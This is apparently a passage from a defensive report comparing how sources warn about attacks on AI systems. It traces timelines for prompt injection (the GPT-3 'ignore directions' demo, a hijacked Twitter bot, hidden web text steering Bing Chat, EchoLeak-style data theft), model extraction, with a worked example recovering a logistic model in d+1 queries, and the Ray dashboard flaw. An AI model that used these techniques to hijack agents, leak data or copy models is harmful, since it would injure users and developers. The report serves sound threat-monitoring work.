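ISO and IEC let some outside organisations take part through "liaisons". The fullest kind lets an international non-profit body read committee documents, comment on drafts and propose new standards, but not vote. Another kind lets an organisation's experts join a working group. An organisation such as OWASP could use a liaison to raise a new attack without waiting for a national body to do so. But liaison statements are sent between organisations, and most readers can't subscribe to them.

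Cost can be another obstacle. DIN sells the English text of the European draft for €149.80 and upwards, whereas NIST's drafts are free.

NIST provided the clearest early signal of 2026 with a request for information on the security of AI agents. An agency may issue this kind of public call for evidence before it has written any guidance. The questions covered threats unique to agents, how those threats might change, where existing security methods fall short, and how to limit and monitor what an agent can access. In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) reports about 400 submissions, though the same slide still calls the request "forthcoming", evidently left over from an earlier version.

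The request showed that NIST considered agent security an open problem, well before any standard dealt with it. It did not indicate which attack to expect next. The submissions might, but anyone could send one, so a submission is no better evidence than an unreviewed preprint.

NIST's CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files written by language models. It then tested whether an agent working there could be hijacked by planted instructions, a form of indirect prompt injection. A second system searches for stronger attacks by trying many variants and developing the most successful ones. NIST concludes from this work that security benchmarks often overstate how safe models are against attackers who adapt.

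CAISI also reports that Chinese models are much more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. Tracking competition with China is one of its official tasks, so it would be useful for someone independent to repeat the comparison.

The blog post about the first of these experiments appeared in January 2025. Fourteen months later, the slides still listed guidelines on agent security as "upcoming". During that time, developers could have tested their own agents with the code that CAISI released.

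The same list of upcoming documents includes guidelines against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. When a competitor does this without permission, it is model extraction. Developers may therefore soon have official advice on an attack that academics first published a decade earlier.

NIST is also trying to speed up the early stages of standards work. It publishes preliminary texts called "zero drafts", collects public comments on them and plans to submit the results to standards organisations. The first two drafts, which were still outlines in March 2026, cover testing and the documentation of datasets and models rather than particular attacks.

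### What consensus can leave out

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition" on important issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition is serious. They must try to resolve it, but may go ahead if they cannot. A single company therefore cannot veto the mention of a weakness in its product.

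A standard normally sets out what to do about a problem, but some very new attacks have no good countermeasure yet. Apostol Vassilev of NIST told Nextgov/FCW in 2025 that attacks were more numerous and more powerful than the available countermeasures. In those cases, a working group can describe the attack without a remedy, recommend a weak one, or wait.

The European draft lets a provider use another measure if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies the choice in its documentation. This allows the group to publish before the research is finished, but it leaves auditors to judge whether the justification is good enough.

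The draft's five main classes of attack, all older ones, fill about 11 pages, while its single clause on threats to generative models, including large language models, fills about one. Many developers would probably consider prompt injection more pressing than some of the attacks that get two or three pages.

The law is a simpler explanation for this than consensus. The five classes follow the list in Article 15(5) almost word for word, and prompt injection isn't on that list. The group was writing a standard to support the article, so it organised the text the same way. An injected prompt might also count as an input designed to make a model err, which would put it under the much longer clause on adversarial examples.

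### Should a standard be expected to warn?

People who write standards could argue that their job is to record what the field has agreed on, not to give warning. A standard that changed with every preprint would be useless in a contract. The ISO and IEC rules reflect this view by reserving the preliminary stage for subjects such as technologies that are "not yet sufficiently mature". A group that cannot settle the technical questions in time can publish a technical specification while it continues to work towards a full standard.

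Standards working groups have a good reason to move slowly. A hospital buying an AI system needs a stable list of questions that every supplier understands in the same way. Adding an attack published last week would help the hospital little if half the suppliers hadn't heard of it and none could test for it.

The defence is weaker when people treat compliance as proof of safety. A supplier can truthfully say that its product meets a standard even if the product is vulnerable to an attack that became public after the standard's text was finalised. The buyer may not know when that happened, because the cover shows only the publication date. The text of ISO/IEC 27090 was finalised seven months before it was published.

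A standard can reduce this problem by requiring organisations to look for new threats themselves. The European draft has clauses on how to identify threats and when in a system's life new tests are needed. A provider could meet these clauses by reviewing the standard's own examples once a year, or by following preprints, advisories and incident reports. To find out which a provider does, an auditor can ask for the most recent attack it considered and the date it considered it.

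## Three attacks traced from first report to standard

The three attacks in this section became public in different ways. People who build and test software reported prompt injection before academics had studied it closely. Academics were years ahead of the companies whose models were at risk from model extraction. Attackers seem to have used a flaw in Ray, a program that spreads AI workloads over many computers, to break in before the flaw was public, and Ray's developers still dispute that it is a flaw.

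The lags below start from the first known report, even if that report was private. Each report's evidence level is based on MITRE's definitions but is not MITRE's own rating. When only the month or year of a report is certain, the lag is a range.

### Prompt injection

The AI security company Preamble found an injection flaw in GPT-3 while using the model to classify text, and emailed the model's developer, OpenAI, about it on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day.

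The public heard nothing for four months, until a team that included Preamble's Jonathan Cefalu posted a preprint on 5 September, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). The abstract mentions a "major security vulnerability" in GPT-3 but doesn't use the term "prompt injection", which wasn't yet popular. The preprint appeared under computational linguistics, so someone who checked only arXiv's security category would have missed it.

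A week later, Riley Goodside showed the attack on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained instructions to ignore those directions and print a taunt instead, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Willison (2022) named the attack on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He wrote that Goodside had posted "yesterday", but the AI Incident Database's copy of the article (2022) dates the tweet to 12 September. Time zones may explain the difference.

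Willison's post explained that this could affect real products, because many developers built them by joining their own instructions and a user's text into one string and sending it to GPT-3. He compared the problem to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Sending the command and the data separately reliably prevents SQL injection. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current design.

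On 15 September, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Users immediately made it reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The AI Incident Database's *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks* gives the same date.

Preamble published its May report on 22 September. Cefalu explained the decision the next day in a comment under *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems*, by Schneier (2022). He cited that month's news coverage and said people were now using the attack "in the wild".

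All of this concerned text that the attacker sent directly to the model. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the page beside the chat. They also published their attack prompts, which let others repeat the tests.

The current text of that preprint describes test applications built on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so it can't be the February version. Some of the stronger evidence may therefore have been added after the preprint's date. The team presented the work at the Black Hat conference in 2023, as Willison noted in *Compromising LLMs*. The research centre CISPA, where three of the authors worked, dates the formal publication of *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) to 30 November of that year.

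| Source | Date | Evidence level | Reporting lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, privately to OpenAI | 3 May 2022 | Feasible | 0 |
| Branch and colleagues | 5 September 2022 | Feasible | 125 |
| Willison | 12 September 2022 | Feasible | 132 |
| Hijacking of the Twitter bot | 15 September 2022 | Realized, if pranks count | 135 |
| Preamble, publicly | 22 September 2022 | Feasible | 142 |
| Greshake and colleagues, indirect form | February 2023 | Feasible, later demonstrated | 274–301 |
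| OWASP's first list for language models | August 2023 | No new evidence | 455–485 |
| NIST's first finished taxonomy | 4 January 2024 | No new evidence | 611 |

The NIST row lists the first finished edition to cover attacks on chatbots. ATLAS has no row because the date of its first entry on prompt injection is unconfirmed.

The evidence for the May report is mainly Preamble's own account. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), an article for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events but cites Preamble for it. Preamble's page now recommends Selvi's article as the definitive guide, so Preamble must have edited the page after September 2022. The preprint and Cefalu's comment show that Preamble was working on the problem by that month. Only OpenAI could independently confirm that it received the email in May.

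Piao and colleagues say that the software company Asana mentioned prompt injection in its disclosure policy in 2020, more than two years before Willison named the attack. But they give the month as June in one place and March in another, so it is safer to leave this out of the timeline until someone finds an archived copy of the policy.

#### Lead time and the first usable warning

The lead times depend on whether hijacking the Twitter bot counts as malicious. The bot was a live product whose owner hadn't agreed to a test, but the users seem to have been joking. If the hijacking counts, Preamble's private report came 135 days before the attack, the preprint ten days before and Willison's post three days before. Preamble's public account came a week after the attack.

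If pranks are excluded, the date is later and the candidates are weaker. The security firm Wiz suspected prompt injection on its decoy servers but had to reconstruct the prompts from the commands that ran. MITRE still rated prompt injection as "demonstrated" in its OpenClaw report of February 2026. The criminals who filled OpenClaw's registry with malicious skills mostly wanted to install data-stealing programs, which they could do without prompt injection.

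Willison's post was the first warning that most readers could have used. It named the problem, described the kind of product at risk and included examples that anyone could try in a minute. The preprint appeared a week earlier, but a product developer would have had to recognise a paper on "handcrafted adversarial examples" as relevant. Greshake and colleagues gave the first usable warning of the indirect form. They described assistants that read an email containing instructions, look up private data and send it on, which is close to what EchoLeak did to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025.

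A reader who followed only OWASP would have learned of prompt injection almost a year after Willison's post. One who followed only reviewed papers would have waited until November 2023 for the full account by Greshake and colleagues. Vendors' announcements would have been no better at first, because OpenAI had the report for months before the public saw anything.

### Model extraction

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues copied models that companies offered through online prediction services. They tested their methods on services run by Amazon and BigML.

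A simple case shows why this can take very few queries. Logistic regression is a basic model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chooses the inputs x and the service returns the probability p. The d weights and the constant b are unknown, but each answer gives one linear equation for them, so the attacker can solve for them with d + 1 suitably chosen queries. If a model rates loan applications from ten numbers and the service returns exact probabilities, the attacker can recover its parameters with 11 such queries.

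Tramèr and colleagues found that withholding the probabilities and returning only the decision, such as "approve" or "refuse", does not prevent attackers from extracting a model, though they need more queries.

Companies took years to address the attack in public. The first disclosure policies to accept reports of it were Google's and Microsoft's, both from 2023. Google said it accepted them because a model's architecture and weights can be sensitive intellectual property. Researchers had already published many papers on the attack by then. Extraction and model inversion, which reconstructs private training data from a model, made up a quarter of the security papers that Piao and colleagues counted from 2020 to 2024.

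In 2026, AI developers reported large-scale copying of their language models through queries. The lags in the table are rounded to the nearest hundred days because some dates are known only to the year.

| Source | Date | Evidence level | Reporting lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | 2016 | Demonstrated | 0 |
| Google's and Microsoft's disclosure policies | 2023 | No new evidence | 2,200–2,900 |
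| OWASP's first list for language models | August 2023 | No new evidence | 2,400–2,800 |
| NIST's first finished taxonomy | 4 January 2024 | No new evidence | 2,600–2,900 |
| Developers' reports of large-scale copying | 2026 | Realized, by their own account | 3,300–4,000 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | 14 October 2026 | No new evidence | 3,600–3,900 |

The last row assumes that the published ISO/IEC standard kept the treatment of model theft that readers of its draft expected.

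#### Is it the same attack?

If the copying of 2026 is the attack that Tramèr and colleagues described, their paper had a lead time of nine to eleven years. In both cases, an outsider queries the service as a customer would and ends up with a model that they didn't pay to develop. Both fit the usual definition of model extraction.

Solving the equations for a logistic regression gives the attacker the original model itself. Nobody can solve for the billions of parameters of a large language model from its written answers, so the copier instead uses distillation, training another model on a large number of those answers. The new model has different parameters and imitates the original, perhaps only at some tasks.

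The defences differ too. Rounding the probabilities makes equation-solving harder but doesn't stop a copier who wants only the text. Someone who needs many answers has to open accounts, pay for queries or avoid usage limits, which a developer can look for in its logs, but eleven queries to a loan model would look like any other customer's.

The campaigns are best described as the same class of attack under a different threat model. Tramèr and colleagues showed that selling access to a model can let customers copy it, which was a good early warning for anyone running a prediction service. But in 2016 they couldn't have told a developer how a rival would copy a chatbot. A closer precedent is the academic copying of a commercial translation model, which Raff and colleagues dismissed in 2023 as impractical because a thief would have to repeat it for thousands of language pairs. That objection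 is weaker for a general language model, since one set of queries can cover many tasks.

The lead time is also an upper limit, because earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed or unreported. Only the company that runs a model sees all the queries, and a copier can look much like a busy customer. The evidence from 2026 has the same weakness, since the developers hold the logs, decide which customers were copying, and have a commercial interest in stopping them.

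The 2016 paper gave the first usable warning, but a reader who followed only academic work could not have told when the danger became real for language models. Waiting for reports of the attack in use would have meant losing about a decade of preparation. A search for "model extraction" could also miss NIST's planned guidance, which refers to "distillation".

### The Ray flaw

Ray's control panel, the dashboard, accepts jobs over the network and runs them on a cluster of connected computers. A job can be any command, and by default Ray didn't check who had sent it, so an outsider who could reach the dashboard could take over the whole cluster. The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) demonstrated this with a job that printed a test server's list of user accounts.

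On 28 August 2023, Bishop Fox told Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, about the missing check and two other flaws. Around the same time, the researcher Bryce Bearchell reported the missing check twice through huntr, a bug bounty platform run by the security firm Protect AI. Huntr closed both reports because Anyscale considered the behaviour part of the design.

On 16 November, Protect AI published other flaws in Ray. It also released a ready-made attack module that used the open job system, but did not describe the missing check as a vulnerability. Attackers got a working tool before many operators had reason to think they had a problem. Protect AI had received a report of one of the other flaws in July 2022, almost 16 months before it became public.

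The CVE record for the missing check was published on 28 November. On 1 December, Anyscale released a version of Ray that fixed the two other flaws Bishop Fox had reported but didn't add authentication. In its updated advisory of 4 December, Bishop Fox recommended running Ray on an isolated network.

Anyscale argued, as its documentation did, that Ray is meant to run other people's commands and that users should keep it on a trusted network. The company also told users that adding authentication was complicated and might break existing systems. This position is reasonable for a tool that only trusted colleagues can reach, but less convincing given how people actually installed Ray. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay Attack AI Workloads Actively Exploited in the Wild* points out that Ray's own deployment guide for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters, encouraged a setting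 that opened the dashboard to every network the computer was connected to. Industry experts Oligo consulted didn't know about the open job system.

When parties disagree about a vulnerability, the CVE programme marks the record as "disputed" and doesn't decide who is right. This one had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but many scanners skip disputed records, so an operator could run a scan, get a clean result and still have an open server.

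#### ShadowRay

Oligo announced the attacks on 26 March 2024, according to the R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters. Most already contained cryptocurrency miners or connections that let an outsider run commands. The servers also held database passwords and access keys for OpenAI, Stripe, Slack and Hugging Face. An attacker could have used some of the Hugging Face keys to replace a company's published models and so reach the people who downloaded them. Oligo doesn't report that anyone did this.

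The oldest trace of an attack was a command that someone had run on a Ray cluster on 5 September 2023.

| Source | Date | Evidence level | Reporting lag (days) | Lead time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop Fox, privately to Anyscale | 28 August 2023 | Demonstrated | 0 | 8 |
| Protect AI's attack module | 16 November 2023 | Demonstrated | 80 | −72 |
| CVE record | 28 November 2023 | Demonstrated | 92 | −84 |
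| Bishop Fox, updated advisory | 4 December 2023 | Demonstrated | 98 | −90 |
| Oligo Security | 26 March 2024 | Realized | 211 | −203 |
| ATLAS case study | October or November 2024 | Realized | 400–460 | −392 to −452 |

According to these dates, every public report came after the first attack. Oligo's own report came 203 days after that attack, which Oligo rounds up to "at least 7 months".

A researcher rather than an attacker may have left the trace of 5 September. The command opened a connection through which an outsider could control the machine. Researchers use the same method to prove that a flaw works, and several were studying Ray at the time. Oligo attributes the trace to attackers, and it found that an internet address later linked to a mining campaign had been accepting connections since that day.

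The first mining program that Oligo noticed dates from 21 February 2024, 85 days after the CVE record. If that were the first malicious use, all the public reports from 2023 would have been early warnings. Even if malicious use began on the earlier date, an operator who took Ray off the internet in December 2023 would have avoided the later attacks.

Most later accounts depend on Oligo. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* lists the campaign as active from September 2023 to March 2024 and describes it as the first known case of its kind, but its only source for this is Oligo's report. Counting the entry, the R Street article and the original report as three confirmations would be the mistake of circular reporting.

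The publication dates in the catalogues can also mislead anyone reconstructing the timeline. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in Google's database of flaws in open-source software, gives its publication date as 28 November 2023. But when Oligo checked the database in March 2024, the entry wasn't there. The date must come from the original CVE record, so it makes the entry look about four months older than it is. The advisory database of the code-hosting company GitLab gives the same November date for an entry that now links to Oligo's report, which appeared four months later.

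#### Later attacks

Attacks continued after the warnings of 2024. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* describes a new campaign in which attackers used hijacked clusters to spread to others. BeyondMachines' *Campaign dubbed ShadowRay 2.0 exploits unpatched Ray AI framework flaw* reports that one wave ended on 5 November 2025 and another began on 17 November. More than 230,000 Ray servers were then open to the internet, compared with a few thousand during the original campaign. These figures include exposed servers that may not have been attacked.

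Ray has offered optional authentication since version 2.52.0. In October 2026, OSV still marked the flaw as disputed and quoted Anyscale's view that the report was irrelevant.

Bishop Fox gave the first usable public warning, in an advisory first published between 16 November and 4 December 2023. The advisory named the flaw, showed how to test for it and recommended a remedy that didn't depend on Anyscale. An operator who relied on a scanner may have learned nothing about the flaw until Oligo's report the following March. Someone who read only research on attacks against models had no particular reason to come across it, because it doesn't involve how a model learns or answers. The European draft standard for the cybersecurity of AI systems would not have helped either, because it leaves conventional software flaws to other standards.

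In this case the vendor, Anyscale, was the first to know about the problem but, for most users, the worst source on how urgent it was. Someone who followed only Anyscale would have seen the problem described as a documented feature.

### How far three cases go

These cases show that the order in which sources report an attack can vary, but not how often each order occurs. All three attacks are famous and left enough records to reconstruct. An attack that nobody noticed, or whose underlying flaw a vendor quietly fixed, would have no timeline to trace.

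The lags are also hard to compare. Model extraction is a broad class of attacks, prompt injection is a technique with several forms, and the Ray flaw is a single missing check in one program. The ten-year history of model extraction would be considerably shorter if it started from the first paper on copying language models. The starting dates for prompt injection and Ray depend on private reports that the researchers later chose to publish, and other people may have reported the same problems earlier without publishing their reports.

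## Comparing and combining the sources

Few organisations have time to follow all six kinds of source, so the table shows what each offers. M marks something that has been measured, even if only for one or two attacks. D marks something documented in rules, records or published descriptions. J marks a judgement based on the known cases.

| Source | Typical delay | Usual evidence level | Who checks | Relevance to operators | Access | Main failure |
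|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints and conferences | Preprint a median of 154 days before the conference, if there is one (M) | Feasible; 20% of papers tested real systems (M) | Moderators for form, later reviewers (D) | Mixed; many attacks need more queries than operators allow (M) | Preprints free (D) | Success rates reflect favourable conditions (J) |
| Independent researchers | 90 days for contest flaws, five months for EchoLeak (D) | Demonstrated (J) | Vendor or contest organiser (D) | High for users of the product (J) | Free after the embargo (D) | Vendor rejects the report or is slow to fix the flaw (D) |
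| Reports of attacks in use | Days (Langflow) to seven months (Ray) after the first known attack (M) | Realized (D) | Mostly the publisher itself (J) | High for exposed servers (J) | Mostly free, some paid feeds (D) | Misses attacks that leave no trace in logs or decoys (D) |
| ISACs and closed groups | Unknown to outsiders (J) | Realized, if a member reports an incident (J) | The centre's analysts (D) | High within the sector (J) | Mostly members only (D) | Non-members get no warning (D) |
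| Catalogues | 11 days (OpenClaw) to over a year (Ray) (M) | All three levels, in ATLAS (D) | Editors and volunteers (D) | Broad, but readers must match entries to their systems (J) | Free (D) | Readers mistake a listing for proof of frequent use (J) |
| Standards groups | 20 months (prompt injection) to over seven years (model extraction), at NIST (M) | No new evidence (J) | Experts, often national bodies too (D) | High for audits, low for new attacks (J) | Free from NIST and ETSI, others charge (D) | Text can be seven months old at publication (M) |

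Only seven of the 36 cells contain a measurement, and none of those concern ISACs. The delays also have different starting points. The figure for preprints is how long before the conference they appear, while the figure for attacks in use is the delay after the first known attack. The column therefore gives only a rough order.

### Why no source is best on all three measures

An ideal source would be early, well supported and relevant. The first two conflict because checking takes time: a vendor has to reproduce a flaw, reviewers have to read a paper, and national bodies have to vote. Reports of realized attacks are always late because they can only appear after an attack has happened.

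Evidence that a new attack is being used is also weak, because attackers have had little time to try it. A lack of known victims means almost nothing a week after a preprint appears. It means more after several years, but developers reported large-scale copying of language models only about a decade after the first paper on model extraction.

Confidentiality makes ISAC members more candid, but it keeps their reports from most of the people who could notice a mistake. Companies that buy threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods, have a similar problem. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 14 professionals who use such services. The buyers found it hard to judge what the vendors could observe, because the vendors keep their methods secret.

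These conflicts apply to kinds of source more than to individual publishers. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues compared dozens of threat-intelligence feeds, which are regularly updated lists of suspicious internet addresses or files. They found no correlation between a feed's speed and its accuracy, though they could check accuracy only by looking for obvious errors, such as listing the addresses of well-known websites. A reader may therefore be able to switch to a faster publisher of the same kind without losing accuracy.

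### Overlap and delay among threat-intelligence feeds

No study seems to have measured how much sources on machine learning attacks overlap, so research on conventional threat feeds is the closest substitute. Li and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. They sorted the address feeds by type of threat, such as spam or password guessing. In four of the six categories, more than 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed.

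Expensive feeds overlap just as little. Bouwman and colleagues compared feeds from two leading vendors. High-end services of this kind cost about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups appeared in both feeds.

A small overlap suggests that each feed covers only a small part of the threat. In the last months of 2018, the second vendor listed 13% of the first vendor's indicators, and the first listed 1.3% of the second's. If both had drawn at random from the same pool, the second vendor would have covered about 13% of the pool and the first about 1.3%. These are only rough estimates, because each vendor sees mostly attacks on its own customers and decoys, not a random sample.

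In a more direct test, Li and colleagues monitored a block of over 16 million largely unused internet addresses, where repeated contact usually comes from someone scanning the internet for targets. They counted 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months. The scanning feeds combined listed less than 2% of these, and only about 10% of those that had contacted more than 10,000 addresses in a day.

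Most of these feeds had a median delay of one to three days behind the researchers' own monitoring. When both paid vendors listed the same indicator, the slower one took more than a month longer on average, though this figure is based on only 44 indicators. One interviewee, at an oil and gas company, often got information earlier from other companies in the sector than from paid vendors.

Social media can be faster still, but usually isn't. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects signs of attacks from several platforms. Of the 1,126 items that also appeared in six public feeds, the system found 18.7% first.

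Catalogues also overlap little. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) compared MITRE's ATT&CK with Malpedia, another catalogue of malware and attackers. Only 3.2% of the report URLs cited in either catalogue appeared in both. Malpedia covered 5.2 times as many attacker groups as ATT&CK, perhaps partly because ATT&CK accepts contributions only from selected organisations. A group's absence from one catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody has reported it.

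Researchers disagree about whether following more feeds helps. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) recommends a wide range of providers, because each has its own speciality. Li and colleagues warn that adding feeds indiscriminately is unlikely to improve coverage much and produces more false alarms.

*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) selects sources one at a time, starting with the one that has the widest coverage and then adding whichever increases coverage most. Public reports by large security vendors came first, with 29.6% coverage. Without them, alerts from US-CERT, a US government service, came first, with 27.8%.

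Paid feeds overlap little, so a second feed consists almost entirely of new items. The same study concludes from this low overlap that paid feeds would add little coverage, which is doubtful. The new items may still be useless to a particular buyer, but overlap doesn't measure that.

### What carries over to machine learning

Sources differ because they collect information differently, and this is the finding most likely to carry over. An AI developer's logs, a honeypot and a university laboratory each reveal attacks that the other two would miss. Combining different kinds of source therefore makes more sense than adding a fourth security blog to three similar ones.

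The percentages don't apply directly to attacks on machine learning systems. Attackers can replace an internet address in minutes, so a month's delay makes many feed entries useless. An attack technique stays relevant for longer, and a developer who first read about prompt injection a month late could still use the warning. Flaws in supporting software are more like internet addresses in this respect, because attackers can exploit them within a day.

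Coverage is also harder to measure. Li and colleagues discovered how little the feeds covered only because they could count scanners independently. Nobody can observe a comparable share of the world's poisoned datasets or injected prompts, so reports of attacks on machine learning systems could be just as incomplete without anyone knowing.

Krawczyk and colleagues propose new indicators for AI systems, such as suspicious model weights and altered training scripts. If feeds of these indicators appear, researchers could compare the feeds using the same measures of overlap and delay.

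The experience of a group that shared information about COVID-19 threats suggests how a specialised AI group could help and how it could fail. According to *Helping hands*, existing defences already covered 58.4% of all the domains on the group's list when it added them, but only 25.1% of the COVID-19 domains. The COVID-19 domains were therefore much more likely to be new to defenders, but they made up only 1.4% to 3.6% of the list because the group had drifted towards ordinary phishing. An AI-ISAC would make the same mistake if it mostly passed on news of AI-written phishing.

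### A monitoring routine

How often to check a source depends on how quickly its warnings lose value. Monthly reading is enough for most preprints, but far too slow for a flaw like the one in Langflow. A reasonable schedule would be:

- Every day, read advisories for the products in use, alerts from the sector's ISAC and new entries in CISA's list of exploited flaws. For open-source software, follow the project's own page as well. An automatic search for product names can cover social media and researchers' blogs.
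- Every month, read the new ATLAS release, the results of recent contests and the titles of new preprints. The author filter tested by Barbieri and colleagues would leave about 200 titles.
- Every year, read new editions of NIST's taxonomy, the OWASP lists and any standards that auditors may soon apply.

The yearly review should also cover the sources. For each warning that led to action, the team can record which source delivered it first, then pick sources by how much each adds to the others. Past speed is a reasonable guide to future speed, since Li and colleagues found that the feeds that were fast in 2016 were still fast in 2018.

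#### Tracing a claim to its original

Before acting on an alarming report, a reader should follow its references back to an account by someone who observed or carried out the attack. That account should give the date, the product and version, what counted as success and the number of attempts. If the references end at a news article or sales page that cites no source, the claim remains unverified.

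Statistics also need checking. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks from a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", which found that 53.6% targeted the model itself. But ATLAS had only 42 case studies in November 2025, so these can't be 500 cases from its catalogue. Readers can't use the percentage to judge what real attackers do until they know what the dataset contains.

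#### Checking preconditions against an inventory

An inventory lets a team compare an attack's preconditions with its own systems in a few minutes. For each system, it should record:

- the model, its version and its supplier
- who can send it input, and which outside documents, emails or web pages it reads
- what data it can reach and what it can do without a person's approval
- the sources of its training data and of any ready-made model it builds on
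- the supporting software, with version numbers, and whether it is open to the internet

An attack like EchoLeak works only if the assistant reads text from outsiders, has access to private data and can send that data out. A team that doesn't know whether its assistant can send data out should assume that it can until someone has checked.

#### Test, mitigate, wait or drop

Once the team has compared a report with the inventory, it has four options.

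| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | No system meets the preconditions | Poisoning through conversations, if the model doesn't learn from them |
| Wait | The attack has worked only in research, and protection is expensive | A white-box attack on a public model similar to the operator's own |
| Test | The attack might work, and a trial is cheap | A new form of prompt injection against a chatbot |
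| Mitigate | The attack works or is in use, or a cheap and reversible step would stop it | A missing password check on a server open to the internet |

A team that decides to wait on a report should set a date to review it again. If the team drops the report instead, it should record the reason so that it can reopen the report if the system changes.

The quality of a test depends on its examples. Krawczyk and colleagues repeat ratings of public prompt injection datasets by the security firm HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer recommends one with 5,000 labelled examples, 60% of them harmless. Without harmless examples, a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score. HiddenLayer advises against another, which has 602,000 examples, because they are unlabelled and cover a narrow range of attacks.

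### A bank and a model developer

A bank that uses a vendor's chatbot can't retrain the model or inspect all its logs. It depends on the vendor's advisories and, if it is a member, on FS-ISAC. It can skip most papers on poisoning and model extraction and ask the vendor once a year how the vendor handles those attacks. The bank does control which documents the chatbot reads, which customer records it can open and which actions need approval. The bank can also use the contract to require the vendor to report incidents and let the bank run tests.

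Paid intelligence is an option mainly for large banks. One bank employee told Bouwman and colleagues that a team of six or seven people costs about €1 million to €1.5 million a year including tools, and that a single feed costs €115,000 to €135,000. In another interview, they heard about a good way to test vendors. A bank that had dealt with an advanced attacker asked four vendors what they knew about the attacker and compared their answers with its own observations. One vendor knew nothing, one was wrong and two were right. After a few more such tests, the bank chose those two.

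A firm that trains its own models has more to read, because it controls more of the system. It has to read advisories for tools such as Ray and LMDeploy every day, and preprints on poisoning, backdoors and extraction are directly relevant. It should also scan every outside model file before loading it. The firm can look for extraction in its own query logs and test white-box attacks on a copy of its model.

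A firm outside the Frontier Model Forum may also be the first to see a new attack. It probably has no comparable group to warn, so it needs to know in advance which vendors, agencies or customers it would tell.

### A decision with numbers

Suppose a preprint shows that hidden text in an uploaded PDF can make some chatbots reveal other customers' data. A bank's chatbot accepts PDFs, and the vendor expects to have a fix in three months. The bank could turn off uploads until then, at a cost of €40,000 in extra staff work. The numbers here are invented.

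expected benefit = chance the attack applies × chance it works × chance of use before the fix × loss avoided

Each chance assumes that the conditions before it hold. The bank puts them at 50%, 20% and 2%, and the loss at €4 million:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 × €4,000,000 = €8,000

This is far less than €40,000, so the bank shouldn't turn off uploads on this evidence alone. But suppose a €1,000 test reliably shows whether the attack applies and works. There is a 10% chance that it does, in which case the expected loss rises to €80,000 and turning off uploads saves €40,000 after costs. The test is therefore worth 10% of €40,000, or €4,000, which is €3,000 more than it costs.

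The result depends on how accurate the guesses are. If all three chances are twice as high as guessed, the benefit is €64,000, and the bank should turn off uploads at once. The calculation is more useful for finding out which guess would change the decision. Here, acting without a test makes sense if the chance that criminals will use the attack before the fix is above 10%, so the bank should look for evidence that they are using it.

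### Counting one report five times

Now suppose that five websites report criminal use of the attack. To keep the example simple, take the bank's 2% as the chance that this claim is true. Assume also that each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning that it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each one then multiplies the odds by four:

new odds = (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × 4ⁿ

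Here n is the number of independent reports, and the chance is the odds divided by one plus the odds. The last column uses the bank's other guesses from above.

| Independent reports | Chance that the claim is true | Expected benefit of turning off uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | €8,000 |
| 1 | 7.5% | €30,000 |
| 2 | 25% | €98,000 |
| 5 | 95% | €382,000 |

If the five reports are independent, the bank can be fairly sure that criminals are using the attack, and it should turn off uploads immediately. If four of them copy the fifth, the chance that criminals are using it is only about 7.5%, and the €40,000 cost is still too high without a test. A bank that counted the copies as independent would overestimate the benefit by a factor of more than 12.

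Copying is common in threat intelligence. Bouwman and colleagues found paid reports that included screenshots of the tweets in which someone had first described an attack. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) examined public collections of YARA rules, which are patterns for recognising malicious files. It found 8.4 million copies of rules, and 89% of the content was duplicated. Rules took a median of 4.2 years to reach the collections that copy from others, so a recent date on a copy doesn't mean the information is new.

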